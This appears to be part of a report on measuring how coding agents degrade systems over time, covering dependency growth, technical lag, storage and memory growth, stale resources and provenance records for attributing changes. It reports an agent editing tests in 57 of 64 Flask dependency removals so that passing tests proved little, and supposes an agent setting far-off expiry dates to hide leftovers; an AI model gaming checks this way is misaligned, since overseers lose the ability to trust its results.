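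Whether agents or people show more net dependency growth depends on the denominator. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents added about 8,300 more dependencies than they removed, and people added about 6,400 more, a figure calculated from the study's totals. The net addition was 15.5% of all dependency changes for agents and 10% for people. Per pull request, it was 0.25 for agents and 0.96 for people, because human pull requests contained six times as many dependency changes on average. People and agents were evidently doing different work, and Singla and colleagues treat the human pull requests only as context.

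These counts also include pull requests that were never merged. In Twist and Zhang's sample, developers merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added a package. An inventory should include only the merged ones, since a rejected pull request adds nothing to the codebase.

The agents' choices were slightly worse for security. Of the package versions they added or updated to, 2.46% had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Moving to a safe version required a major-version upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of people's. The agents' pull requests introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people's fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. Again, the tasks were not matched, and someone whose job is to update vulnerable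 packages will have a better balance.

If an operator tells an agent to cut the package count, the count can fall while the maintenance burden grows. Kitada and colleagues instructed their agent to remove Flask's dependencies one by one. It removed all 64 that it listed across two runs, 12 of them as a side effect of removing another. In 13 of the remaining 52 cases, it copied the package's source code into the repository, which left Flask's maintainers with more code to look after and meant they would no longer receive the package's fixes automatically. In 17 other cases, it removed or simplified the feature or development tool that needed the package. The agent edited the tests in 57 of the 64 removals, so passing tests did not prove that Flask still behaved as before. The inventory should therefore include copied packages and record where their code came from.

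### How far behind the packages are

Technical lag is the distance between the packages a system uses and some ideal set, usually the newest releases. *MALTA* (2026) defines it by two choices: a "gold standard" to compare with, and a function that measures the distance. Version lag counts the releases that a project has missed. Time lag is the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest one. The libyear measure expresses time lag in years and adds it up over the project's packages:

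libyears = Σ (release date of newest version − release date of version in use).

A project with one package two years behind, one six months behind and one up to date has 2.5 libyears of lag. Some tools count only direct dependencies, but *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) also includes transitive ones. The total grows with the number of packages, so an operator comparing projects of different sizes should divide it by that number.

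Lag grows even when nobody touches the system, which makes it easy to blame the wrong agent. The lag of any one package has two parts:

lag now = lag when chosen + newer releases since,

where the second part is the time between the newest release at the date of the choice and the newest release today. Suppose an agent adds a package in March, choosing a version 14 months older than the newest one. By September, the package's developers have put out another release, five months after the one that was newest in March. The lag is now 19 months. The agent's choice accounts for 14 of them, and the other five belong to whoever is responsible for updates. Human projects accumulate plenty of lag too. According to *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (2018), releases of JavaScript packages that had any lag were 7 to 9 months behind on average from 2015 onwards.

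Agents often start with an old version of a package because they recall it from their training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a feature without naming a package, and ran each task three times. It counted a version as outdated if the manifest did not resolve to the newest release as of 2 October 2026. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs where it used the expected package (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

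Most of the outdated versions came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs from a list of ready-made steps. Every GitHub Actions run declared an outdated version because both agents typed versions from memory, such as version 4 of a common step when version 7.0.1 was current. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any Python or JavaScript run, mainly because they used commands that look up the newest release. For Maven, Opus consulted the online package index before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek consulted it in 14 and declared an outdated version in 19. The rate seems to depend on whether the agent looks up the version, so an operator may be able to lower it through tools and instructions without replacing the model.

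The researchers also tested their own tool, which blocks an outdated version and tells the agent which one to use. With it, 93% of the outdated Opus runs and 96% of the outdated DeepSeek runs ended on the newest release. The newest release may not always be the right target, because both agents sometimes deliberately chose an older version that another part of the project required, and some teams wait several days before updating. A team with a seven-day wait should measure lag against the newest release that is at least seven days old. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026) notes that counts of days and versions leave out update effort and security risk, among other things.

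### Splitting up storage growth

The dependency studies offer no evidence on how often agents fill disks or leave cloud servers running, because they did not track the files agents leave behind or the servers they start. The methods in this section are ordinary bookkeeping, and the figures that illustrate them are invented.

Storage growth alone is a poor measure of degradation, because a successful service also stores more. The operator has to separate data that users want kept from data that the system produces as a by-product, such as logs, caches, build output (the files made when a program is compiled), snapshots (saved copies of a disk or database) and agents' workspaces. The operator can then divide each kind by creator. Suppose a company's storage grows from 500 GB to 740 GB in a month. The table shows the net growth in gigabytes, after deletions.

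| Kind of data | Agent A | Agent B | Everyone else | No record | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained user data | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Logs | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Caches | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Snapshots | 45 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Build output | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent workspaces | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 25 | 140 | 10 | 240 |

Agent A accounts for 27% of all growth, which is the relevant figure for buying disks. For judging the agent, the relevant figure is its share of growth outside user data, which is half. Most of A's share is snapshots, so a rule for deleting old ones would solve more of the problem than replacing A would. Because 10 GB has no recorded creator, B's share could be anywhere from 25 to 35 GB.

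Each kind of data needs its own baseline for normal growth. Logs grow with traffic, so a rise in bytes per request is stronger evidence of a problem than a rise in total bytes. A cache should stop growing when it reaches its size limit, so a missing limit is a warning sign. Workspace storage grows with the number of sessions. An agent that copies the whole repository for each session also reinstalls the packages, which multiplies dependency sprawl. If each copy takes 1.5 GB, including 1.2 GB of packages, 16 abandoned workspaces take up 24 GB, of which 19.2 GB is 16 copies of the same packages.

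Snapshots make storage use harder to attribute because many storage systems save only what has changed since the previous snapshot. Ten snapshots of a 100 GB disk might take up 130 GB in total. If agent A made the first and agent B the other nine, A's snapshot holds most of the data, but deleting it may free very little because the later snapshots still depend on that data. For shared data, an operator can report both the total size of what each creator made and the space that deleting all of it would free.

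### Growth caused by the code an agent wrote

An agent can also cause growth long after its session ends, through a program that keeps data it should discard. Storage records then list the program as the creator, so the operator has to trace the code that writes the data to the agent.

The best evidence on this concerns memory. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) made four small web services with Bolt, a platform that builds applications from written prompts. One merged images, one stored credit card details, one monitored processes and one checked whether other services were online. All four passed their functional tests. The researchers then sent each service a steady stream of requests for 50 hours, and memory use rose in all of them, by about 1.5 GB in the credit card service. A short test would have missed this slowdown,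 which Parnas called kidney failure.

*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), a follow-up by Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, covered the same four services as the 2025 study in three versions each: JavaScript from Bolt, Python from ChatGPT and Rust from Gemini. Memory rose over 48 hours in 11 of the 12 programs. For three of the services, the researchers also tested similar human-written Python programs from GitHub under the same kind of load, a comparison missing from the 2025 study.

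| Service | Memory growth, ChatGPT's Python version | Memory growth, human-written Python version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image converter | 3.7 MB per hour | 8.2 MB per hour |
| Process monitor | 2.3 MB per hour | 3.3 MB per hour |
| Uptime checker | 2.8 MB per hour | 5.0 MB per hour |

In all three pairs, the human-written program's memory use grew faster. The paired programs were not exact equivalents, and the sample is too small to rank people and models. But the result weakens the claim that memory growth is peculiar to generated code, which a reader might infer from the first study alone.

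Neither study proves that the programs themselves were leaking memory, because the researchers measured memory use for the whole server, and an operating system normally uses spare memory to cache recently read files. They did find likely causes in the code, which fit the inventory identity closely because both programs created items without always removing them. The Python credit card service kept each pair of phone and card numbers in memory, with no way to delete pairs or limit the total. The JavaScript image converter could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed.

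The growth rate also depends on the service's load. The JavaScript credit card service from Bolt grew by about 37.7 MB per hour in the first study, with 0.01 seconds between requests, and 1.9 MB per hour in the second, with 0.1 seconds between requests. The code may also have differed, so load might not explain the whole gap. An operator comparing two agents' programs should at least divide the growth by the number of requests.

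### How long things last

A large stock can come from creating many items or from keeping them for a long time. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the two:

L = λW,

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the rate at which new ones arrive, and W is the average time each one stays. The law holds for long-run averages when the system is stable, meaning that items leave about as fast as they arrive.

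An agent that creates 40 snapshots a week and keeps each for two weeks will hold about 40 × 2 = 80 snapshots at any time, whether it has been running for two months or two years. A second agent also creates 40 a week but never deletes any, so Little's law gives no steady level for it. After 26 weeks it will hold 40 × 26 = 1,040 snapshots. A chart of new snapshots per week would show no difference between the two agents.

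Creation rate can also make an agent look more wasteful than it is. An agent that makes 200 snapshots a week and keeps each for a day holds about 200 × 1/7 = 29 at a time, fewer than the tidy agent's 80.

Occasional deletion failures are harder to notice. Suppose the first agent's clean-up fails for one snapshot in 20. Of the 40 it makes each week, 38 last two weeks and two are never deleted. After 26 weeks there are 38 × 2 + 2 × 26 = 128 snapshots, and after a year there are 180. Someone checking in the first month would find fewer than 90 and probably not be concerned.

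The law can also be used to check quickly whether a deletion rule is working. If an agent creates 40 snapshots a week and its stock has been steady at about 300, the average snapshot lasts about 300/40 = 7.5 weeks. If the rule is to delete snapshots after two weeks, something is keeping them longer. The operator should rule out a policy change before blaming the agent, since doubling the retention period from two weeks to four would double the stock even if the agent behaved the same.

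### Testing whether a resource is stale

A stock of 1,040 snapshots is a problem only if nobody needs them. A resource is stale when it no longer serves a purpose, but an operator cannot tell that from the disk alone. Operators commonly use four tests instead, and each one flags some resources that are still needed and misses some that are stale.

| Test | Live resources it wrongly flags | Stale resources it misses |
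| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has used it for a set time | a yearly tax job, or a disaster backup that nobody has needed | files that a virus scanner reads every night |
| It has no owner | shared systems older than the rule on naming owners | a server whose named owner left the company |
| No live resource refers to it | a report that people open by hand | a database that a live service still lists but never calls |
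| Its purpose has ended | a test server that another team has started using | a branch for a task that nobody marked as finished |

The first test is the easiest to run but the riskiest for resources that are rarely needed. With a 90-day limit, a job that runs once a year looks stale for about 275 days of the year. Raising the limit to 13 months would keep the job from being flagged, but an abandoned server at $50 a month would then cost about $650 before anyone noticed it. Setting a separate limit for each kind of resource makes more sense. Disaster backups should be exempt from this test, because a good one may never be used. The operator can instead check whether the backup is within its retention period and still restores properly.

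The third test follows references from resources that are known to be live, such as the servers that customers connect to. The operator marks everything these resources refer to, then everything the newly marked resources refer to, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. Anything left unmarked is a candidate. Counting references instead of following them would miss an abandoned server and an abandoned disk that refer only to each other. The method needs a complete map of references, but a search of the code may miss those an agent creates by building a web address from pieces while running.

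Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when most resources are live. If 200 of 2,000 resources are stale, a test that catches 90% of the stale ones finds 180. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,800 live ones, that adds 90. A third of the 270 flagged resources are therefore in use, so deleting them automatically would be reckless. Requiring two tests to agree shortens the list but misses more stale resources. Switching off a server for a week before deleting it gives people a chance to object.

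Errors in flagging stale resources distort attribution most when they affect some agents more than others. An agent that prepares yearly accounts and keeps backups will have more resources wrongly flagged than one that builds test pages. If the first has 60 flagged items and the second has 40, the first looks worse. Suppose the operator inspects ten from each and finds that five of the first agent's items are live, but only one of the second's is. The estimates become 30 stale items for the first agent and 36 for the second, which reverses the order. Samples of ten are too small to establish which agent left more stale items, but they show that the original ranking was unreliable.

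A count also gives every stale item equal weight. An old branch costs almost nothing, an idle server costs money every hour, and a forgotten credential does no harm until someone steals it. Branches and credentials need their own counts. For servers and storage, the operator can multiply each item's daily price by the number of days it has been stale. Ten idle servers at 2 dollars a day each cost 20 dollars if someone finds them the next day and 1,800 dollars if it takes 90 days, so the cost depends as much on how quickly someone removes them as on the agent that created them.

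### Owner references and expiry dates

The tests are unreliable mainly because they rely on guessing a resource's purpose, which nobody wrote down. An agent can record the purpose when it creates the resource, in a field that software can check later.

An owner reference links a resource to the thing it exists for. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a field for this, and by default it deletes an owner's objects when someone deletes the owner. An operator can apply the same idea to an agent's work by linking each test server, database and branch to the pull request that needed it. Once the pull request closes, every linked resource that still exists is a candidate for deletion, and one query can count them. The best owner is something with a clear end, because if an agent names itself as the owner, the link may stay valid for years after the task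 is over. A separate tag naming the agent that made the resource provides evidence of authorship.

An expiry date is useful for items with no natural owner, such as a snapshot taken before a risky change. The agent sets the date when it creates the item, and anyone who still needs the item must renew it. The operator can count the overdue items, which are those past their date that nobody has renewed or removed. For example, if 40 of an agent's snapshots reach their date in one week and the agent has deleted 36, renewed three and ignored one, the count rises by one.

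Expiry dates can still overstate or understate how much an agent leaves behind. A resource in use becomes overdue if its users forget to renew it, so the operator should give a warning and a grace period before deleting it. An agent can also set every date ten years ahead, which keeps its overdue stock at zero however much it leaves behind. A maximum period for each kind of resource prevents this, and yearly jobs and disaster backups need a longer one than test servers. The operator should also track the share of new resources that have a date or an owner. If an agent sets a date for only half of what it creates, the overdue stock covers only that half.

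## Recording which agent made each change

The accuracy of an inventory divided by creator depends on the record of who created each item. For code, that record usually comes from Git, the program that keeps most repositories' histories. Git stores an author name, an email address and a message with each commit, but it doesn't verify them and has no field for an agent. Operators and researchers therefore rely on other evidence, which ranges from hints that a project uses an agent to logs that link a specific action to a specific credential.

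### Clues left in the repository

Configuration files are the weakest evidence of which agent made a change. Many coding agents read their settings from files in the repository, such as a `.cursorrules` file or those in a `.claude/` folder. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) points out that these files suggest a tool may have been used but do not show which commits it wrote. Someone may also have added the file and never run the agent.

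Branch names can help attribute a pull request to an agent. A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and some agents start their branch names with a prefix such as `cursor/`. But anyone can type that prefix, and a person can add commits to an agent's branch.

Each Git commit records an author name and email, which can identify the agent that made it. For example, GitHub Copilot's coding agent uses the login `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, Git often lists the developer as the author, but a co-author line at the end of the commit message can also credit the agent. Liu and colleagues used logins, emails, author names and co-author lines to find commits by AI tools and measure how often each assistant introduced faults. They found identifiable traces of 29 tools.

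All of these traces are easy to fake or misread. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes on GitHub, notes that a contributor can write any co-author line and that a person's name can resemble a tool's. It therefore treats each trace as a declaration that an agent took part, not as verified authorship.

### How researchers label agents' pull requests

AIDev is a public dataset that links GitHub repositories to pull requests by agents. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, extended it to cover January 2024 to November 2025 and gave every pull request one of twelve labels: ten named agents, "bot" for other automation, and "human". They applied these rules in order, with signals specific to an agent ahead of generic ones:

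1. The branch name starts with an agent's prefix, such as `cursor/` or `claude/`.
2. An agent's account opened the pull request, such as `codegen-sh`.
3. The first commit's author is an agent, such as `google-labs-jules[bot]`.
4. GitHub lists the account as a bot, so the label is "bot".
5. Nothing has matched, so the label is "human".

For Claude, they also searched descriptions, comments and reviews for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". This search can find pull requests that a person opened from their own account, but it could also match one where the phrase appears only in a reviewer's comment.

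The rules revealed several wrong labels and missing pull requests in the original dataset. However, the third rule could miss an agent that took over at the second commit, and a pull request by two agents gets only one label. The last rule matters most for attribution, because it attributes a pull request to a human when there is no evidence of an agent.

Two checks suggest how often agents' pull requests end up in the human group. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the "human" pull requests in its dataset. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used rules that also covered descriptions and discussions. A manual audit of 150 pull requests found that these rules had missed AI involvement in three (2.0%). With only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%.

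Neither check can count agents that left no trace, and there may be many. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no co-author lines from AI agents. But some of the students wrote in their project descriptions that AI tools had produced parts of the work.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by guessing authorship from style. The classifier in *AgenTag* separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 score of 0.89 (a score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms), but it scored 0.81 on repositories outside its training data. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for commits without an agent's signature. These guesses help find mislabelled items in a large dataset, but they are poor evidence against a particular agent because a person with a similar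 style could have written the change.

### Records written while the agent works

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, records authorship at the moment of editing rather than inferring it later. After each edit or shell command by a supported agent, it compares the files with their previous saved state and assigns the new lines to the agent's session. It counts lines that change between the agent's actions as human-written. When someone commits the work, the extension attaches a note to the commit. For example, the note might assign lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file to one session, and lines 9 and 22–30 to another. It also lists each session's agent, model and human author, and links to the full conversation.

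Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for similar records that tools from different makers could share. Each record lists ranges of lines and labels the contributor of each as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find out who wrote a line, a program uses Git's "blame" command to identify the commit that last changed it, then looks up the record for that commit and finds the range containing the line. A range can also have a hash, a short code calculated from its text, so a program can recognise the lines after they move, but editing even one character changes the hash.

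The specification is at an early stage. A record can be valid even if it shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without naming the agent or model. The sample records would fail the specification's own format check because they use the version number 0.1.0, and the check accepts only two-part numbers. Cursor lets each tool decide where to store the records and how to handle rewritten Git history. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consultancy's short review, reports early interest from teams that need better traceability. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that joins the record of which lines an agent wrote with the record of the session that produced them.

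### Separate credentials and cloud logs

A credential is a key or token that lets a program into a system. It is stronger evidence than a name in a commit because the system checks it before accepting a request. If each agent has its own credential, investigators can use the logs of the repository host and the cloud provider to tell the agents apart.

A cloud audit log lists requests to create, change or delete resources, along with the time and the identity that made each request. The provider writes the log, and an agent without special permissions cannot edit it. A resource tag is a label on a server, disk or database, such as `agent=report-builder`. Tags are easier to search, but an agent can leave them out and anyone with the right permissions can change them, so the operator should check them against the log. If the log shows that one agent's credential created 340 disks and only 300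 of them carry its tag, a search by tag will miss 40. The operator needs to compare the two before the log expires, because a forgotten disk can exist for longer than the log is kept.

Even a separate credential does not identify the whole agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that existing standards for cloud credentials establish which server or container (a packaged program with its own files) is running, but not which model. Someone could replace the model and keep the credential. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and an accountable human. They designed this for open networks where no central authority can issue identities. An operator who controls the whole system can more simply keep a dated list of the model, software, instructions and permissions behind each credential.

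### What a usable record holds

The table shows the six things an operator needs to know about a change, with invented examples.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | `report-builder`, set-up 12 | changes from two different set-ups look like one agent's work |
| Model version | `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | an upgrade halfway through the month goes unnoticed |
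| Session | 8841 | the operator cannot find the other changes from a bad run |
| Instruction | the task, plus version 7 of the standing instructions | the model gets the blame for following a bad order |
| Approving human | the reviewer who merged pull request 512 | nobody knows whom to ask why the change went in |
| Time | 14:30 UTC on 23 January 2026 | the operator cannot match the change to a rise in a metric |

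The set-up number should point to a full description of the software, permissions and settings, including the effort level.

Cursor's format has fields for the tool, model, conversation and time, and can link to the prompt, but it has no field for the approver. Git AI records a human author, who may not be the person who approved the change. The approver's name is usually in the pull request's review history, so adding the pull request number to the record is an easy way to link the change to its approver.

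### How records go wrong

Shared credentials are a common cause of missing evidence. If three agents use one token, the log records all their changes under one user, and giving them separate tokens later doesn't show which agent made the earlier changes. If an agent runs with a developer's own key, the log attributes the agent's changes to the developer.

Human edits can also obscure an agent's role in a change. Suppose an agent writes a 40-line function and an engineer rewrites 15 lines. A per-line record would correctly attribute 25 lines to the agent and 15 to the engineer, but it would also list as human any workaround that the agent's design forced on the engineer. Even a change in spacing can alter the recorded author. In October 2025, Git AI warned that running a code formatter could cause an agent's lines to be recorded as human, and that copying and pasting them lost the attribution.

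Many teams squash commits, combining all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that this erases metadata researchers would use to track AI. Co-author lines may survive if the new commit's message includes them. Notes like Git AI's are also vulnerable because they refer to a commit by its identifier, and the squashed commit has a different identifier. The extension copies its notes to the new commit, but its *Changelog* reports that several teams found authorship notes missing or misattributed after squashes and similar operations. The developers say they have fixed those cases.

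When an agent starts a sub-agent to do part of its task, the sub-agent's changes may be recorded as the parent's. If the parent runs on an expensive model and hands the coding to a cheaper one, the record then shows the wrong model. Git AI now stores sub-agents' transcripts and links them to the parent session. An operator needs both agents' records because a problem may come from the parent's instructions or from how the sub-agent carried them out.

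Labels can also go missing when a tool changes. Git AI silently stopped tracking some edits when updates to Copilot's command-line program, Codex and Cursor renamed their editing tools or added new ones. This is particularly bad for comparisons because it affects one product at a time. An agent whose edits go unrecorded for three weeks will seem to have caused no problems in that period. Counting each agent's labelled lines every week would reveal the drop.

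Finally, people can forge labels or copy them by accident. A developer might paste an old commit message that still has an agent's co-author line. *Comprehension Audits* deliberately counts such copies as AI involvement, which is reasonable for estimating how widely people use AI but not for judging one agent. Requiring each agent to sign its commits with its own key would make forgery harder, as long as nobody else can use that key.

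### How missing labels distort a comparison

Suppose agents made 400 of a repository's commits, 15% of them faulty, and people made the other 600, 10% of them faulty. Each group has produced 60 faulty commits, and the true gap between their fault rates is 5 percentage points.

Now suppose half of the agents' commits have no label, and a rule like the one for AIDev counts them as human. The apparent human group has 800 commits, of which 60 + 30 = 90 are faulty, a rate of 11.25%. The labelled agent commits still have a fault rate of 15%, so the gap appears to be only 3.75 points. In general,

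apparent gap = true gap × H / (H + uA),

where H is the number of human commits, A is the number of agent commits, and u is the share of agent commits without labels. Here that is 5 × 600/800 = 3.75.

The agents' share of all faulty commits changes even more, from 60 out of 120 to 30 out of 120. An operator would conclude that agents wrote a quarter of the faulty commits when they had written half.

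The formula assumes that labelled and unlabelled agent commits are equally likely to be faulty, which may not be true. The table keeps the same 60 faulty agent commits but divides them differently between the two halves.

| Faulty labelled commits | Faulty unlabelled commits | Apparent agent rate | Apparent human rate | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 11.25% | 3.75 points |
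| 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 20 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 10% | 12.5% | −2.5 points |

Missing labels can hide a difference, double it or reverse it. They could reverse it in practice if developers leave the label on work they are proud of and remove it from hasty fixes.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the remaining label errors in their data mostly add noise to the date when a project adopted agents, so they probably pull the estimated effects towards zero. That is plausible for their design, which compares whole projects over time, but label errors could still bias a comparison between two agents if one loses its labels more often. An operator can check for this by tracing who really made a random sample of the commits labelled "human", then correct both the counts and the fault rates.

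### An experiment with missing evidence

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested how losing provenance affects blame in a simulated mining settlement. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, and the face collapsed days later. A tribunal with fixed rules then named a culprit or left the collapse unexplained. The simulation recorded every true cause, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. The inhabitants in this part of the study followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

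In this experiment, each warning about a mine face carried a provenance stamp, which recorded the reading that the warning had replaced. If the stamp showed that the danger had jumped overnight, the tribunal examined the face closely for tool marks. Without the stamp, a sudden alarm looked like an old one, and the tribunal could miss the marks. The researchers varied the probability that a warning kept its stamp and collected 102 verdicts on sabotaged faces at each level, from ten runs with different random starting points.

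| Chance of keeping the stamp | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent party blamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% or 75% | 70 | 28 | 4 (3.9%) |
| 50%, 25% or 0% | 35 | 28 | 39 (38.2%) |

The tribunal delivered as many verdicts as before even as its evidence got worse, and one routine check on the grounds for its verdicts looked better. The clearest warning was an internal count, the number of alarms it classified as sudden, which fell from 35 to zero. An operator should similarly track what share of changes have a complete record, because a report that names an agent for every fault can look just as conclusive when half the records are missing.

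Losing a quarter of all records may not be safe, even though the sharp change came between 75% and 50%. Marsden and colleagues caution that the threshold's position came from how they chose which stamps to drop. The sample is also small, and the whole increase in false blame came from five of the ten runs. The stamps described evidence about a mine, not which agent made each change, so 38.2% is not an estimate of how often an operator would blame the wrong agent.

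In another part of the experiment, the researchers hid all the physical tool marks. The tribunal then fell back on what the inhabitants believed and blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 verdicts. When the researchers hid the beliefs too, it left all 102 collapses unexplained and blamed nobody. But beliefs helped when the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, and the tribunal named the right saboteur in all 32 verdicts that relied on first-hand testimony. These results favour keeping "no record" as a separate category, instead of labelling unknown authors as human, and attributing those changes only on direct evidence.

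### The case for detailed records, and their cost

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that audits of single components cannot explain harm that arises from their combination. Suppose one agent saves every report to a cache and relies on a nightly job to delete old ones. A second agent, asked to remove unused code, deletes the job because nothing else calls it. Each change looks correct on its own and passes its tests and review, but together they fill the disk within a month.

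They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω as

κ = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ₋ₚ),

where τ is the sequence of events that took place and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without p's relevant decisions. If the chance of a full disk was 90% with an agent's changes and 20% without them, κ = 0.7. Responsibility also depends on what each party could reasonably have foreseen, so the record has to show what information it had at the time. Whatever responsibility they can't assign to a party goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap.

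Provenance records help with τ, but the counterfactual must still be estimated, and Hu and colleagues accept that κ can't be observed directly. In the full-disk example, removing either agent's change might have prevented the problem, so both would have a κ close to 1. Dividing the shared effect between them requires a further rule. Hu and colleagues' preliminary experiments showed that software can predict from the early steps of a run whether the run will fail. This is useful for stopping a bad run, but a step can predict failure without causing it, for instance because agents take that step more often on hard tasks.

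The claim that explicit provenance is the only workable basis for responsibility therefore seems too strong. An operator could limit the size of the cache without knowing who filled it, or estimate an agent's overall effect by pausing it for a month. But neither method would reveal that two reasonable changes had combined badly, and the argument for detailed records is convincing in that case.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such records add costs, which large organisations can bear more easily than small ones. They reply that a lack of trust limits the use of agents more than the cost of these records does. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it does not show that a particular operator should record everything.

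The storage needed depends mostly on whether the operator keeps full conversations. If 2,000 sessions each produce a 5 MB transcript and a 5 KB record of which lines the agent changed, the transcripts take up 10 GB and the records only 10 MB. Even small records can be a problem in a busy repository. Git AI's developers found that at around 1,000 commits an hour, users' attempts to save notes could collide and some notes were lost, so they added a separate database.

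Transcripts also raise greater privacy concerns than the short record, because they can contain passwords, customers' data and a detailed account of how an employee works. Git AI scans and redacts sessions and stores them outside the repository. On its team platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. This restriction protects employees from casual surveillance, but an investigator may need the employee's help to see the instruction behind a bad change. One compromise is to keep the short record for as long as the code exists and delete the transcript after a fixed period. Gradual degradation can take months to notice, so before the transcript is deleted, the operator should copy the instruction into the short record with any private details removed.

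## Comparing the system before and after each change

Once an operator knows which agent made a change, measuring the system just before and just after the change shows how much a metric moved with it. This method is called differential attribution. Liu and colleagues applied it to static-analysis warnings, which they call issues, in commits that carried traces of an AI tool. For each commit, they took these steps:

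1. Run the same analysis tools on two versions of each changed file: the parent, which is the version just before the commit, and the version the commit produced.
2. Pair issues in the two versions that have the same rule, the same message and the same or a nearby line number. These issues existed before the commit and have at most moved.
3. Count an unpaired issue in the new version as introduced, but only if it lies on a line that the commit changed.
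4. Count an unpaired issue in the parent as fixed.
5. Run the tools on the repository's latest revision and look for each introduced issue by its rule and the code around it. An issue that turns up there has survived.

In librealsense, an Intel software library, Copilot replaced a value with a named constant but never defined the constant. The undefined name was new and on a line changed by Copilot's commit, so the issue is attributed to that commit. Three weeks later, the maintainer added the missing definition on another line. Rerunning the analysis detects this kind of fix even if nobody edits the faulty line.

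When an agent adds ten lines at the top of a file, every old issue below them moves down ten lines. Unless each issue is paired with the same issue in the earlier version, the agent will seem to have introduced them all.

The changed-line condition also guards against false attributions, but it misses some issues that an agent did cause. If an agent deletes the only code that uses an imported package, the import becomes unused, but the method doesn't attribute this issue to anyone because the import line itself didn't change. The condition doesn't apply to fixed issues, which count wherever they were in the file, so the method tends to make commits look cleaner on balance than they were.

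### What Liu and colleagues found

The current version of the study covers about 302,600 commits by five assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It analyses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, and between 7.5% and 14.8% of each assistant's commits introduced at least one. Of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest revision of the repositories.

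An earlier version of the study, with slightly different totals, gives the average number of issues that each assistant introduced per commit.

| Assistant | Commits | Repositories | All issues | Code smells | Runtime bugs | Security issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 139,300 | 2,431 | 1.96 | 1.734 | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| Cursor | 19,791 | 717 | 1.56 | 1.455 | 0.030 | 0.079 |
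| Gemini | 12,770 | 681 | 1.38 | 1.250 | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| GitHub Copilot | 117,851 | 4,473 | 1.27 | 1.134 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Devin | 14,650 | 300 | 0.87 | 0.807 | 0.017 | 0.042 |

Code smells are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables or handlers that catch every error without reporting it. They made up 89.1% of the issues.

Issues were distributed very unevenly across commits. Only 26,564 commits, 8.7% of the total, introduced any issue, and those commits introduced about 18 each, so a few large commits can determine an assistant's average. The assistants' ranking also depends on the measure. In the earlier version, Copilot's commits were the least likely to introduce an issue (17.3%) and Gemini's the most likely (28.7%), while Devin introduced the fewest issues per commit and Claude the most. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with 8.7% overall unless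 they exclude commits with no code to analyse. The current range of 7.5% to 14.8% is more consistent with the overall figure.

The assistants also removed many issues. In the earlier version, their commits fixed 449,984 code smells and introduced 431,850, a net reduction of 18,134. They introduced more runtime bugs than they fixed, and nearly twice as many security issues. The current version reaches the same broad conclusion. The net reduction in code smells is only about 4% of the number introduced, so the new issues that the method misses on unchanged lines could erase it. The method also gives an agent the same credit for deleting a function with ten issues as for fixing all ten.

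Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human-written ones. They argue that commits known to be free of AI help are hard to collect, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The study therefore can't show whether the assistants introduced more issues than people would have.

### Why the ranking is not a causal ranking

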